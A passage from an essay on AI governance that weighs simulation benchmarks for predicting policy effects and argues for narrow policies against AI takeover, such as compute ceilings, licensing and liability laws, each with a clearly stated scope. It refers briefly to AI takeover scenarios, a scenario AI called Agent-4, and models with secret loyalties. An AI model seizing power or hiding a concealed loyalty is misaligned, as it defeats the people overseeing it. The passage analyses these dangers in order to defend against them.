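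Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-Bench*, criticise policy simulations for relying on plausibility, and cite the 2024 study as an example. They built a test from 1,233 laws and other policy documents, with records of whom the policies affected and whether those people or companies gained or lost. A model trained on the records best predicted who gained and lost. Simulations in which several AI agents played the different parties were no more accurate, though they revealed more about how coalitions might form. Tests like this can expose a simulator that is bad at predicting the effects of ordinary laws, but they can't show that a good one would be right about AI takeover, for which there are no past cases.

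*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) defends a more modest use of simulations: exploring how conclusions change across many plausible assumptions. This suits AI takeover better than prediction does. The scenarios still need to vary, though, because a thousand versions of one plot would mostly repeat its assumptions.

### The case for a policy with one purpose

A policy doesn't have to address every danger to be worth adopting. If the ceiling in the worked example affected only giant training runs, it would still remove 30 points of risk. Narrow policies are also often easier to check. A company can hire people to try to steal its model weights and see whether they succeed, but it can't run a similar test of a promise to keep humanity's options open.

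A government can also combine narrow policies so that each addresses dangers the others miss. It could set a compute ceiling, strictly limit who controls the licences, and separately fund research on how people can keep their influence in an automated economy. This may be better than searching for one measure that does a little about every danger. The combination needs its own test, because one measure may weaken another. Plan A's publication rule, for example, makes a secret loyalty harder to hide but spreads efficient algorithms, which could weaken a compute ceiling.

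Supporters of a policy drawn from one story need to state which dangers it does and doesn't address. Supporters of a compute ceiling, for example, would say that it addresses AI that needs giant training runs, does little about gradual loss of influence, does nothing about an efficient algorithm on modest hardware, and could help the licensing authority seize power. They would also name a development that would lead them to reconsider the ceiling, such as a small laboratory matching the leading models with a hundredth of their compute.

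Unless a policy's supporters state which dangers it addresses, legislators may believe they have dealt with AI takeover when they have dealt with only one form of it. A clear scope also protects a narrow policy from unfair criticism. For example, critics couldn't fairly fault a liability law for failing to stop Agent-4 if its supporters had offered it only as a remedy for harms like the Hugging Face break-in.
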